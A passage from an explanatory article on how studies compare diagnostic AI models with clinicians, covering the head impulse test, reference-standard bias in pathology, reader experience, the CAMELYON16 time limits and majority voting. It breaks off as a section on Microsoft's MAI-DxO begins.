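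Reading these recordings takes expertise that most emergency departments lack, so the researchers developed models to do it. They trained the models on 252 patients from Royal Prince Alfred Hospital, 149 with neuritis and 103 with a stroke, and tested them on 49 patients from Liverpool Hospital, 33 with neuritis and 16 with a stroke. The models received the raw head and eye speeds from ten head turns per canal. The researchers trained each of four algorithms twice, once on all six canals and once on only the two horizontal canals, which made eight models. They also tested a rule that classified a patient as having neuritis if the lower of the two horizontal gains was below 0.73, the best cutoff in the training patients.

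Three of the experts were neuro-otologists, doctors who specialise in disorders of balance and hearing, and the fourth was a specialist nurse. They had 4 to 30 years of experience in the field. Each worked alone and received only a deidentified image of the patient's test, showing the traces and gains for all six canals, with no rules for reading it. Their majority opinion counted as the experts' answer, and a fifth specialist was available to break ties.

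No tie was possible, because three of the four experts agreed on every test patient. The fourth disagreed with them on six. The published scores imply that the fourth expert was correct for 44 of the 49 patients, the majority for 42 and the best model for 43.

The published percentages also allow a reconstruction of the confusion matrices:

| | Neuritis called neuritis | Neuritis called stroke | Stroke called stroke | Stroke called neuritis | Accuracy |
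|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-canal model | 30 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 88% |
| Experts (majority) | 29 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 86% |
| Six-canal model | 29 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 84% |
| Simple cutoff | 28 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 76% |

The sensitivity and specificity are easy to misread because the researchers made neuritis the "positive" diagnosis. They chose it because the head impulse test is best at identifying neuritis. The two-canal model's sensitivity of 91% is the share of neuritis patients it correctly identified, and its specificity of 81% is the share of stroke patients it correctly identified. A "false positive" here is a stroke patient diagnosed with a harmless illness, whereas in most studies it is a needless alarm. The two-canal model made three of these errors, the experts three, the six-canal model four and the simple cutoff seven.

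A doctor who trusted the cutoff would have reassured 35 of these patients that they had neuritis, when one in five of them had actually had a stroke. With the two-canal model, 3 of the 33 patients reassured would have had a stroke. *Bridging the Translational Gap in Artificial Intelligence for Otology and Neurotology* warns about this error because false reassurance could delay the diagnosis of a stroke. Wang and colleagues (2026) made stroke the positive diagnosis, which fits the usual meaning of sensitivity.

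### How fair the comparison was

Much of the design was sound. The test patients came from a different hospital, so none of them could be in the training data, and the researchers tuned the models only on the training patients. Every test patient with neuritis had an MRI more than 48 hours after symptoms began. An earlier MRI can miss 20% to 50% of strokes in this part of the brain, according to *Video head impulse testing to differentiate vestibular neuritis from posterior circulation stroke* (Thomas, Sharobeam and colleagues, 2022). But four features of the study make its result less certain than it looks.

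The researchers chose the best of their eight models by its score on the test patients. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this multi-test leakage, because the test data helped to select the model. With 49 patients, chance alone can easily shift a score by about five percentage points, so the highest of eight scores is likely to be high partly by luck. The accuracy of the eight models ranged from 71% to 88%. When the researchers pooled both hospitals' patients and split them again, the order changed, with the best six-canal model at 85% and the best two-canal model at 83%.

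The selection also affects the claim that machine learning outperformed the simple cutoff. The difference was statistically significant for the two-canal model but not for the six-canal one. It would have been cleaner to choose one model using only the training hospital's patients and then test it once. The researchers did this with the cutoff, and its accuracy fell from 85% on the training patients to 76% on the test patients.

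All four experts, and the specialist who would have broken a tie, were authors of the paper. One of them, Miriam Welgampola, also co-wrote the 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues, which appears to describe the group that the test patients came from, since both papers start from 279 referrals to Liverpool Hospital in almost the same period. She may therefore have known roughly how many strokes to expect, though deidentified images would have hidden which patients had them. Nothing in the results suggests that this knowledge helped or that anyone deliberately underperformed. Still, outside specialists could have done the job, and they would have been a better choice than researchers who hope that their model will match the experts.

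Like the specialists in the eye studies, the experts had less information than they would in a clinic. In the 2026 study, a rule based on experts' findings from the bedside head impulse test and two other eye checks was correct for 94.6% of patients at Royal Prince Alfred Hospital.

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two-canal model and the experts (p = 0.56 by McNemar's test, which a later section explains), but they had too few patients to show that the two perform equally well. The model and the experts each caught 13 of the 16 strokes, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 62.5% to 100%, so the model could miss a third of strokes or hardly any. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 26 neuritis patients and 16 strokes, but this was to detect a difference between the two diseases in the length of the first catch-up saccade,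 not a difference between a model and an expert.

To establish equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, then collect enough cases to rule out anything larger. Suppose doctors would accept a model that missed at most five more strokes in every hundred than the experts did, and the model and the experts disagreed about one stroke in ten. The study would then need roughly 300 strokes by the standard formula. Liverpool Hospital contributed 16 in more than three years. Even so, *An update on neuro-otology and neuro-ophthalmology* (Tarnutzer, Strupp and Lehner, 2026) describes the models as "as accurate" as blinded experts.

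The most serious problem is incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study is part of the reference standard, the method used to decide the right answer. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same X-rays and scans. The problem is common. In 10 of the 18 studies of infection in newborns, the reference standard included a blood test that researchers were also using as a comparison.

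In the head impulse study, a patient counted as having neuritis only if the video test showed a weak reflex in a pattern typical of neuritis, or if the bedside test was abnormal and the video showed matching catch-up saccades, so no one with an entirely normal recording could be in the neuritis group. The experts judged the recordings partly by the same patterns, and the models learned from diagnoses that relied on them. Stroke diagnoses relied on CT or MRI instead, so the bias mainly affects the neuritis half of the table. It probably raised the scores of both the models and the experts without giving either a clear advantage. Even so, the best models, the experts and the cutoff all misclassified two test patients as having strokes when they had a rare form of neuritis that affects only the lower branch of the nerve.

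The definition also determined which patients were included. Most studies find an abnormal video test in 91% to 98% of patients with neuritis, but one found normal results in up to 81%, according to *Negative Video Head Impulse Test in Acute Vestibular Syndrome*. Any neuritis patients with normal results at Liverpool Hospital would have been left out of the neuritis group. Thomas and colleagues listed 19 patients with unspecified disorders of the balance organs and 21 with migraine, and Wang and colleagues included neither group. In an emergency department, the model would have to label these patients too. Since it has only two labels and many of these patients have a normal reflex, it would probably label many of them as strokes, and the table includes none of those false alarms.

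Thomas and colleagues faced the same difficulty and called their own accuracy figures "problematic" because their definition of neuritis included the head impulse test. A definition without this overlap is hard to find because the current diagnostic criteria, which Tarnutzer and colleagues reproduce, require clear evidence that the reflex is weak. An MRI taken four hours after an injection of contrast dye can show signs of the illness without testing the reflex, but in one study it did so in only 26 of 53 patients.

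## Settling the right answer, with pathology as the hard case

In the head impulse study, the definition of neuritis relied partly on the test that the models and experts were reading. Even without such overlap, a reference standard can be weak, because every way of settling a diagnosis produces some errors. Errors unrelated to those of the classifier or the clinician would lower both scores and make the two harder to tell apart. But the reference standard's errors often resemble those of one side, which gives that side an unfair advantage.

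Suppose one pathologist's reports are the reference standard, and they are wrong for 10 patients in 100. A classifier that was right about all 100 patients would score 90%, while one that copied the pathologist, errors included, would score 100%.

### Five kinds of reference standard

One way to rank the usual methods for settling the right answer is by how little they depend on the opinion of clinicians like those being compared with the classifier. A later outcome depends on it least, followed by a genetic test, a biopsy, an expert panel and a single clinician's report.

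A later outcome, such as death from the cancer, does not depend on anyone's reading of a slide. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues, 2021) used this standard for prostate cancer, which pathologists grade from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, the model's risk score had a C-index of 0.87, against 0.75 for the standard grades. Like the AUC, the C-index measures how often a score ranks a pair of patients correctly. In *AI-based prostate analysis system trained without human supervision*, Walhagen, Bengtsson and colleagues (2022) also trained their model on outcomes, arguing that training on subjective grades limits how accurate an AI grader can be.

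Outcomes take years to observe, and treatment changes them. A man whose pathologist correctly graded his cancer 4 may have surgery and live, which makes that grade look too high and a classifier's grade of 2 look right. Judging grades by outcomes can therefore make pathologists look less accurate than they are when their grades decided who was treated.

A genetic test is nearly as independent of the slide's appearance. But it exists only for diseases with a known genetic marker, and the results on file come only from patients whose doctors ordered it.

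A biopsy gives radiologists an outside check on what they saw in a scan, although a needle samples only a small part of an organ. *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy* reviewed 37 studies of men who had a biopsy and later had their prostate removed. The biopsy grade matched the grade of the whole prostate in 44% to about 70% of men. It was too low in 14% to 67% and too high in 5% to 26%.

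A biopsy can't serve as an outside check on pathologists, because reading it is the task under test, but they can get more evidence from the same tissue. For example, benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells, which cancers almost always lose, and a special stain shows whether the layer is there. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* explains that international guidance recommends this stain for small suspicious areas that can't be diagnosed from the ordinary slide. A reference standard that includes such stains contains information that neither the readers nor the model had.

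An expert panel relies only on opinion, but several opinions can offset one person's mistakes, a protection that a single report lacks. In *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026) tested a model called GleasonAI on 10,366 biopsy cores, thin cylinders of tissue removed by needle, from 1,028 Swedish patients. One pathologist's grades were the reference standard. GleasonAI reported cancer in 481 cores that the pathologist had called benign, and called 150 of the pathologist's cancers benign. Some of those 631 disagreements may be the pathologist's mistakes, but the design counts them all as the model's errors.

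The ranking also depends on the question. A genetic test may be the best way to identify a tumour's type but reveal little about how dangerous it is.

### When only some patients get the definitive test

Doctors don't biopsy people who seem healthy, so in a study based on hospital records, the patients with a definitive answer are mostly those a clinician already suspected of having the disease. The resulting distortion is called verification bias.

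In the invented clinic of 1,000 patients, Reader B found 70 of the 100 who had the disease and raised 60 false alarms, while the classifier found 80 and raised 90. If only the 130 patients whom Reader B flagged have a biopsy, and the hospital records everyone else as healthy, Reader B's 30 misses are counted as healthy patients correctly identified.

The classifier does worse. If it catches 80% of cases whether or not Reader B found them, it detects 56 of the 70 Reader B found and 24 of the 30 Reader B missed. Those 24 are its most valuable results, but they count as false alarms.

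| | True sensitivity | Recorded sensitivity | True specificity | Recorded specificity | True accuracy | Recorded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader B | 70% | 100% | 93% | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Classifier | 80% | 80% | 90% | 88% | 89% | 87% |

Leaving out the patients who had no biopsy doesn't help. Reader B flagged all 130 remaining patients, so sensitivity is still 100% and specificity falls to zero.

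A better design is to biopsy everyone flagged by either Reader B or the classifier. That would take about 240 biopsies instead of 130 and find 94 of the 100 diseased patients. Reader B's sensitivity would appear to be 74% and the classifier's 85%. Both figures are too high because they leave out the six patients whom both missed, but their ratio is correct, so the study would rank the two fairly. A random check of one in ten of the unflagged patients would more likely than not include none of the six, so researchers usually have to follow the whole group and see who falls ill.

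A similar gap appears in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a commercial AI system, Paige Prostate, into routine care at three specialist hospitals in England. In one phase, at two of the hospitals, pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before they looked at the AI's. The protocol required another opinion only when the two differed by more than a set amount, so nothing in it would have sent a case for review if both had missed a cancer.

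The second pathologist also knew the first one's opinion, as is normal in a hospital. The researchers then measured the AI's sensitivity against the final report, which was written with the AI's output in view, and got 96.7% at one hospital and 96.4% at the other. The study therefore has incorporation bias as well as partial verification. The design suits the researchers' main purpose of seeing how AI changes everyday work, but those sensitivities are probably higher than an independent check would find.

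### Readers who think like the panel

When a panel decides the right answer, readers score well by agreeing with the panel. Readers who trained in the same tradition as the panel, or who draw the line between normal and abnormal in the same place, have an advantage whether or not the panel is right.

*Inter-rater reliability of needle EMG pattern classification among physicians* (Seliverstova, Pyatkov and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of agreement without any AI. Needle EMG records the electrical activity of muscles. Four experts independently classified 30 recordings as normal, muscle disease or nerve disease, and then met to settle their differences. Nineteen other physicians classified the same recordings.

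The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The four experts' first ratings matched the panel's final answers with a kappa of at least 0.85. The other physicians averaged 0.69, with individuals ranging from 0.29 to 0.90. The four of them with more than ten years' experience averaged 0.80, which suggests that the panel's answers reflect real skill. But the experts had an advantage because their own ratings went into the panel's answers, and Seliverstova and colleagues point out that the experts' score is not an external validation.

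The physicians recognised only 70% of the recordings that the panel had labelled muscle disease. They may have missed subtle disease, or the panel may have labelled too many recordings as muscle disease. The panel classified the electrical pattern alone, without the patients' diagnoses, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

A classifier trained on a panel's labels can reproduce the panel's habits more thoroughly than any colleague could, because the loss function treats habitual errors the same as correct labels. If the panel tends to call borderline growths cancer, the model lowers its loss by doing the same. If the same people, or people who think like them, then set the reference standard for the test, the test counts those calls as correct.

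This may have happened in a study of hereditary diffuse gastric cancer, a rare inherited disease in which tumour cells scatter through the stomach wall. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, Lomans, Angerilli and colleagues (2025) trained models to find three types of tumour cell. Five pathologists then marked the cells in 19 test images, an average of 1,435 cells each. The study compared each reader with every other and counted two marks as a match if they were within 10 micrometres and named the same cell type.

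The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the first reader's marked cells that the second reader also marked with the share of the second reader's that the first also marked.

| Agreement (F1) | Pathologists with each other | Best model with pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Any tumour cell | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Typical signet ring cells | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Atypical signet ring cells | 0.34 | 0.41 |
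| Other tumour cells | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three types | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The pathologists mostly agreed on where the tumour cells were but often disagreed on their type. The model agreed with the pathologists slightly more than they agreed with each other, which Lomans and colleagues describe as surpassing the human benchmark.

That description is too strong. Two of the five pathologists had reviewed and corrected the model's training labels, so they were judging a model they had helped train. Comparing the model's agreement with those two to its agreement with the other three would show how much this mattered.

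There is also a statistical reason to expect the result. If each reader's judgement is a shared view plus some personal noise, and two readers' ratings correlate at 0.49, a model that reproduced only the shared view would correlate with each of them at 0.70, the square root of 0.49. It would agree with each reader better than the readers agree with each other, even if the shared view were wrong. F1 is not a correlation, but averaging out the readers' noise can raise it too.

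The task was also unfamiliar, since pathologists normally judge a whole lesion rather than sort its cells one by one. When the researchers compared the mix of cell types in each lesion, agreement among the pathologists was much higher, at 0.77 on a different 0-to-1 scale, and the model's was 0.82.

### Spitz tumours

Skin pathology is one of the few fields where a single study can compare two kinds of reference standard. Spitz tumours are growths of pigment cells that mostly appear in young people. They can look very like ordinary melanoma under the microscope, but most are harmless, so mistaking one for the other can lead to the wrong treatment. The two usually differ genetically. Ordinary melanomas often carry a BRAF or NRAS mutation, while Spitz tumours carry an HRAS mutation or a fusion of two genes.

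Lucassen, Romers and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors*, collected 772 growths from the university hospital in Utrecht, 393 Spitz tumours and 379 melanomas, all confirmed by stains or genetic tests. They trained models on 580 and kept 192 for testing. Four pathologists from other hospitals, each with at least five years' experience of skin pathology, reviewed 100 of the test cases. They saw one slide per case, along with the patient's age, sex and the site of the growth. For this comparison, the model got the same slide but no clinical details.

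The three tasks were to tell Spitz tumours from melanomas and, for the Spitz tumours, to identify the genetic change (one of three gene fusions, or "other") and to say whether the tumour was benign, intermediate or malignant.

| Accuracy | Spitz or melanoma | Genetic change | Benign, intermediate or malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 81% | 28% | 35% |
| Pathologist 2 | 79% | 44% | 40% |
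| Pathologist 3 | 71% | 33% | 33% |
| Pathologist 4 | 76% | 36% | 36% |
| Pathologists' average | 77% | 35% | 36% |
| Model | 89% | 52% | 54% |

The model outperformed every pathologist on every task, but only one of the 12 differences, with Pathologist 3 on the first task, was statistically significant. With 100 cases for the first task and at most 50 for the other two, chance could produce most of the individual differences. All 12 favor the model, which makes a real advantage more likely, but they are not independent because they share the same model and cases.

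The published figures also show which mistakes the pathologists made. They answered the second and third questions only for growths they had called Spitz tumours, and the four gave such answers for 43, 50, 46 and 39 of the 50 genuine Spitz tumours. Together with the accuracies, these counts imply that the pathologists called a melanoma a Spitz tumour in 71 of 200 readings and made the opposite mistake 22 times. Pathologist 2 recognised every Spitz tumour but only 29 of the 50 melanomas.

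One explanation is that readers may have become too ready to diagnose Spitz tumours if they realised that these made up half the cases, a far higher share than most pathologists see. The model also overdiagnosed Spitz tumours. Across all 192 test cases it called seven Spitz tumours melanomas, and its accuracy of 86% implies that it called about 20 melanomas Spitz tumours.

For the first two tasks, the reference standard was largely independent of how the slides looked. It also limited which cases Lucassen and colleagues could include, because each growth needed a confirmed genetic type and pathologists don't order genetic tests for every melanoma. Other hospitals had sent about 80% of the cases to Utrecht for an expert opinion. The scores therefore mostly reflect difficult referrals, and both the classifier and the pathologists would probably do better on routine slides.

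The third task had a weaker reference standard. Pathologists in Utrecht had classified each Spitz tumour as benign, intermediate or malignant, using extra stains and genetic results as well as the slide, but no strict criteria exist for combining these findings. The model had trained on the same hospital's decisions, whereas the four readers came from elsewhere, so part of its lead may come from having learned how Utrecht's pathologists separate the three categories.

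The model itself was also only about as accurate on this task as calling every tumour benign would have been. Its accuracy on the full test set was 51%, which Lucassen and colleagues compare with 33% for random guessing. But 53% of the Spitz tumours in the collection were benign, and the researchers kept the mix in the test set similar.

Lucassen and colleagues list several reasons why the pathologists may have done worse than they would at work. Pathologists normally use extra stains and genetic tests for these questions, but here they had neither. Rare types were more common among the cases than in practice. The pathologists did all three tasks at once, while the researchers had trained a separate model for each. The slides and viewing software were also probably unfamiliar to them. The study is good evidence that an ordinary slide contains information about tumour type that these pathologists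 did not fully use. Like the eye studies, it is much weaker evidence about diagnosing patients.

### Grading prostate cancer

Grading prostate biopsies is among the most studied tasks, and nearly all the comparisons use pathologists as the reference standard. The Gleason system describes how far a tumour's glands have lost their normal structure, with patterns from 3 to 5. A biopsy gets a score for its main patterns, such as 3+4, which converts to a grade group from 1 to 5. Pathologists often disagree on whether a tumour is pattern 3 or pattern 4. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* reports kappas between pathologists of 0.30 to 0.70.

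In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026), a model and 11 pathologists judged 150 slides from India. Two specialists in urological pathology set the reference standard without extra stains. The model and the pathologists performed similarly at detecting cancer. The model found all 109 cancers and raised three false alarms on the 41 benign slides. The pathologists, by majority opinion, missed two cancers, both small, and raised two false alarms.

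The model did worse at grading. It matched the specialists' grade for 57 of the 109 cancers, graded 47 too high and only five too low. It overgraded 47 of the 71 cancers that were not already in group 5, the highest group, and put none of the four group 1 cancers in group 1. Yet its quadratically weighted kappa was 0.87, which sounds excellent. This version of kappa quadruples the penalty when an error doubles in size, so many one-grade errors lower the score only slightly, and it ignores whether the errors are too high or too low.

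Saraf and colleagues traced some of this overgrading to folded tissue, air bubbles, poor staining and inflammation, so those cases were clearly the model's errors. The training labels may also have increased its false alarms, because the developers had labelled two borderline conditions as pattern 3 cancer so that the model would not miss anything suspicious. Two urological specialists gave final approval to the training labels, and two set the reference standard for the test. If they were the same people, the test was easier for the model than for the 11 pathologists.

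Browning and colleagues' hospital study provides a rare look at the pathologists' grading errors alongside the AI's. Among 386 patients, 19 had a grade that changed after the pathologist saw the AI's output and the case had a review. Taking the final grade as correct gives these counts:

| | Too high | Correct | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 109 cancers in India | 47 | 57 | 5 |
| AI, 19 regraded cancers in England | 8 | 9 | 2 |
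| Pathologist's first grade, same 19 cancers | 7 | 0 | 12 |

The AI tended to grade high in both studies, and the English pathologists tended to grade low. The bottom two rows are not error rates. The 19 cases are on the list because the pathologist's grade changed, so the pathologist could not have been right about any of them. Across the two hospitals, the AI and the pathologist gave different grades to 114 cancers, and in most of those the pathologist's grade stood. The reviewers knew that grade, which may have made them more likely to keep it.

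GleasonAI showed the same tendency in the Swedish study. When the reference pathologist had placed a cancer in group 1, the model tended to place it in group 1 or 2, and its developers had deliberately made it flag possible cancer readily. For some of the cores, Ji and colleagues also had grades from three pathologists. On 548 cores that two pathologists had graded differently, each pathologist's average agreement with the other two was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.67, and the model's average agreement with all three was 0.62. On 347 cores chosen at random, the pathologists' figures ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 and the model's was 0.90. A model's agreement with the same specialists can therefore look mediocre or excellent, depending on which cases get a second opinion.

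Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, found similar agreement on slides from Iraq. The average kappa was 0.801 between AI and pathologists and 0.799 between pathologists. They also checked the AI's worst errors, in which it called a benign slide at least group 2, or the reverse. A third pathologist, who didn't know the earlier opinions, re-read the nine slides on which at least two of the three models had made such an error. The new readings cleared one model of four of its five errors, another of eight of its nine, and the third of six of its seven.

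This shows that a reference standard set by one or two pathologists can be unreliable, even for serious errors, but it does not show that the models were nearly always right. The third pathologist would have wanted extra stains on every slide to confirm the diagnosis. He works in Norway, and the models had trained on slides from Sweden and Norway, so his grading habits may match those the models learned. The check also covered only the slides on which the AI seemed wrong. That could raise the AI's score but never lower it, because slides on which the AI and the first pathologists made the same mistake still counted as correct. A fair check would include a random sample of the slides on which they agreed.

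Muhammad Ali and colleagues conclude that researchers will eventually have to test such models against what happens to patients. Ji and colleagues began doing this with 965 of the Swedish men. Those whose cancer GleasonAI put in group 3 died of prostate cancer at about twice the rate of those in group 1, and the rate was higher still in group 5. The model found no cancer in 58 of the men, 18 of whom died of the disease. Ji and colleagues didn't have comparable overall grades from pathologists for each patient, so the results can't show whether the model's grades or a pathologist's predict death better.

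## Choosing the clinicians and their working conditions

Even if researchers hide the diagnoses and establish the correct answers reliably, the result can still depend on which clinicians they choose and how much time they give them. A clinician's accuracy depends on training, workload, equipment and practice, while a classifier gives a scan the same score no matter how many it has already processed.

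### Who counts as an expert

The clinicians in a comparison may be trainees, general practitioners, specialists or subspecialists. *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning* compared a model with 12 junior pathologists still in training. The model did better than their average on 100 slides of stomach tissue. This suggests it could help trainees, but it is weak evidence of how the model would compare with the senior pathologists who supervise them.

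Years of experience are an imperfect guide to skill. *Accurate diagnosis of colorectal cancer based on histopathology images using artificial intelligence* compared a model with six pathologists on 1,831 slides. The two pathologists who slightly outperformed the model had 7 and 12 years of experience, and the four who did slightly worse had 1, 3, 5 and 18. This order may be due to chance, because the scores were so close (98.1% accuracy for the model, 97.1% for the average pathologist). A pathologist with 18 years' experience may also see fewer bowel samples than a colleague with seven. The number of similar cases a clinician judges each year would probably be a better measure, though it is harder to collect.

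The clinicians' specialty also matters, because a task may fall outside a doctor's usual work, as triage did for the two physicians in the emergency department study.

Which clinicians to choose depends on what the researchers want to claim. If a hospital may replace a specialist's reading with a classifier's, the classifier should be compared with specialists. If the classifier is for a rural clinic with no dermatologist, it should be compared with the general practitioners who see those patients now.

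### Skin lesions and 652 physicians

Few studies have enough readers to show how much experience changes the result. A study of skin lesions that Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026 is an exception. The cases came from an online test of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lighted magnifier, and were a realistic mix of common, rare and atypical lesions, according to Dermatology Times. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), each of the 1,117 cases included an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image, and the patient's history and basic details. Readers had to name the type of lesion, which is harder than calling it benign or malignant.

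According to the abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, each test consisted of 100 cases drawn at random from the collection in a controlled mix. The 652 physicians completed 1,092 tests between March 2023 and August 2025, or nearly 100 readings of each case.

Anriot and colleagues compared the physicians with three algorithms. One was an older type of neural network, and the other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model introduced in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024). A foundation model is a large model that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. One version of PanDerm worked from an image alone, and the other also had photographs and patient data.

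| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Novice physicians | 59.1% |
| All physicians, average | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| Physicians with under 3 years' experience | 68.2% |
| PanDerm, image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |

Anriot and colleagues would have found the image-only model 13 percentage points ahead of the doctors if they had recruited only novices, and two points behind if they had recruited only the most experienced physicians. The ASCO Post's headline, *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, is based on the comparison with experts. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* also includes the comparison with less experienced readers.

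The average for all physicians mostly reflects doctors early in their careers, because half were 33 or younger and three quarters were 37 or younger. The group with under three years' experience probably leaves out the novices, since its average is higher than the overall average.

The physicians had the photograph, the dermoscopic image and the patient's history, so the version of PanDerm that had the same kinds of information is the closer match. It trailed the most experienced physicians by eight points, and even physicians with under three years' experience did slightly better than it. A clinic would prefer the image-only version, but picking the better of two models after seeing their test scores gives the chosen model a small advantage, as with the eight models in the head impulse study.

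Practice could also have contributed to the experts' lead. Physicians took the test 1.7 times on average, so some must have repeated it and grown used to its format. If experienced dermatologists repeated it more often than novices, part of their lead reflects familiarity with the test.

### Time limits and CAMELYON16

CAMELYON16 is an early and influential example of how working conditions affect the human score. The competition, whose results were published in 2017, was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The test set had 129 slides of sentinel nodes, the nodes that a spreading cancer usually reaches first, and 49 of the slides contained cancer. For difficult slides and all those that looked clear, the organisers set the reference standard with a special stain that makes stray cancer cells easy to see. The 32 submitted algorithms received only ordinary slides without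 this stain.

Eleven Dutch pathologists judged the same slides. Ten were in practice and one was a trainee, and three of the eleven had a special interest in breast disease. They used a microscope, as they usually did, and rated each slide on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor". The organisers asked them to finish in about two hours, a target based on trials with four other pathologists. There was no penalty for going over, and the pathologists took between 72 minutes and three hours.

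One further pathologist, with more than ten years' experience, worked without a time limit and took about 30 hours.

| | Time per slide | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pathologists, average | about 1 minute | 63% | 99% | 0.81 |
| One pathologist, no time limit | about 14 minutes | 94% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Best algorithm | not recorded | depends on threshold | depends on threshold | 0.99 |

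In CAMELYON16, the best algorithm had a higher AUC than any of the 11 pathologists who worked under a time limit, whose AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Seven of the 32 algorithms were significantly better than these pathologists as a group. The best algorithm's lead over the pathologist who had 30 hours was small enough that it could have been due to chance, so the finding that AI beat pathologists applies only to the comparison with the time limit.

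Most of the metastases the pathologists missed were small. They found 93% of the macrometastases, which are at least 2 millimetres across, but only 38% of the micrometastases, which are smaller. Even the best of them missed 37% of the slides that had only micrometastases. The test set contained a higher proportion of these slides than a hospital would normally see, which lowered the average sensitivity.

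The table can't show how much of the gap was due to time. The pathologist with no time limit also looked at digital slides on a screen, had over two years' experience with them, and had to mark every deposit, which forces a more thorough search. And this was only one person, who may have been very good. The stomach cancer study was better designed to separate these effects. The researchers divided the 12 trainees at random between microscopes, digital slides and digital slides with AI help, and tested them with and without a one-hour limit.

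A minute per slide may be close to the normal pace. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* describes a later hospital trial in which researchers timed pathologists during routine work on sentinel nodes. Without AI, they averaged six minutes and four seconds on 7.5 slides, or about 49 seconds per slide. This figure comes from only 12 timings, 11 of them of the same pathologist. The unassisted pathologists' sensitivity was 56%, not far from the 63% in CAMELYON16, although the trial also counted tiny clusters of cells that the competition left out.

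The time limit in CAMELYON16 was more realistic than the lack of a follow-up test. In the Netherlands, a special stain was already mandatory for nodes that looked clear, so a pathologist who missed a small deposit would usually get another chance to find it. CAMELYON16 measured the first look well, but a patient's diagnosis depends on the whole procedure. Pathologists who know that the stain will follow may also look less carefully at the ordinary slide.

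### Tools and practice

The CAMELYON16 organisers let the panel use microscopes. Many other comparisons, probably including the Spitz tumour study, handicap clinicians by making them use unfamiliar software. A reader who can't quickly zoom, adjust the contrast or compare two views will miss things they would notice at work.

Researchers can reduce the effect of unfamiliar software with a practice round, in which readers use the study software to judge a few dozen cases from outside the test set before any answers count. It also helps to record how long each reader takes. If accuracy is still rising and reading time still falling by the end, the readers were still learning the software during the test.

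Clinicians also look things up in their normal work, but many studies forbid it. The ban can be justified when a study measures how much a model helps clinicians. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* asked 42 orthopaedic physicians to diagnose 40 cases, first alone and then with a language model's suggestions. The physicians couldn't consult references between the two rounds, because a textbook might then have improved their answers instead of the model. The ban is harder to defend when a study compares a doctor with a model, because the model has been trained on much of the medical literature while the doctor has to rely on memory.

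### One clinician or a majority vote

With several readers, researchers can compare the classifier with the average reader or with the readers' majority vote. The vote is usually more accurate. Suppose three readers are each right about 80% of patients and their mistakes are independent. The vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong about the same patient, which happens for about 10% of patients.

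If three readers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). Their majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five readers the vote is right 94% of the time, and with 11 about 99%. A classifier with 90% accuracy would be more accurate than each of the 11 readers but clearly less accurate than their vote.

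Real readers gain less from voting because they find the same cases difficult. In the head impulse study, the vote matched the opinion that three of the four experts shared, and the fourth did slightly better than the vote.

Majority voting can lower sensitivity when most readers miss a disease. The average pathologist in CAMELYON16 found 38% of the micrometastases. If 11 such readers missed them independently, a majority would find only about 21%. The loss would be smaller in practice because some micrometastases are obvious and others nearly invisible, but a majority vote still misses any cancer that most of the readers overlook. Voting would remove most of the false alarms, since few readers would raise the same one.

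The fair comparison is with the care that patients receive. If one pathologist normally signs the report, the average pathologist's performance shows what a patient can expect, while a majority vote of 11 pathologists represents a service that no hospital provides. If a hospital sends difficult cases to a panel, the fair comparison is with the panel. A study can report both results so that its audience can use the relevant one. Comparing the classifier with the best individual is less useful, because the highest score in a group is usually partly luck. The next section covers how the number of pathologists affects the uncertainty of the result.

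### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A Microsoft study shows how much clinicians' working conditions can change their scores. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, the doctor or the system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests one step at a time until ready to name a disease.

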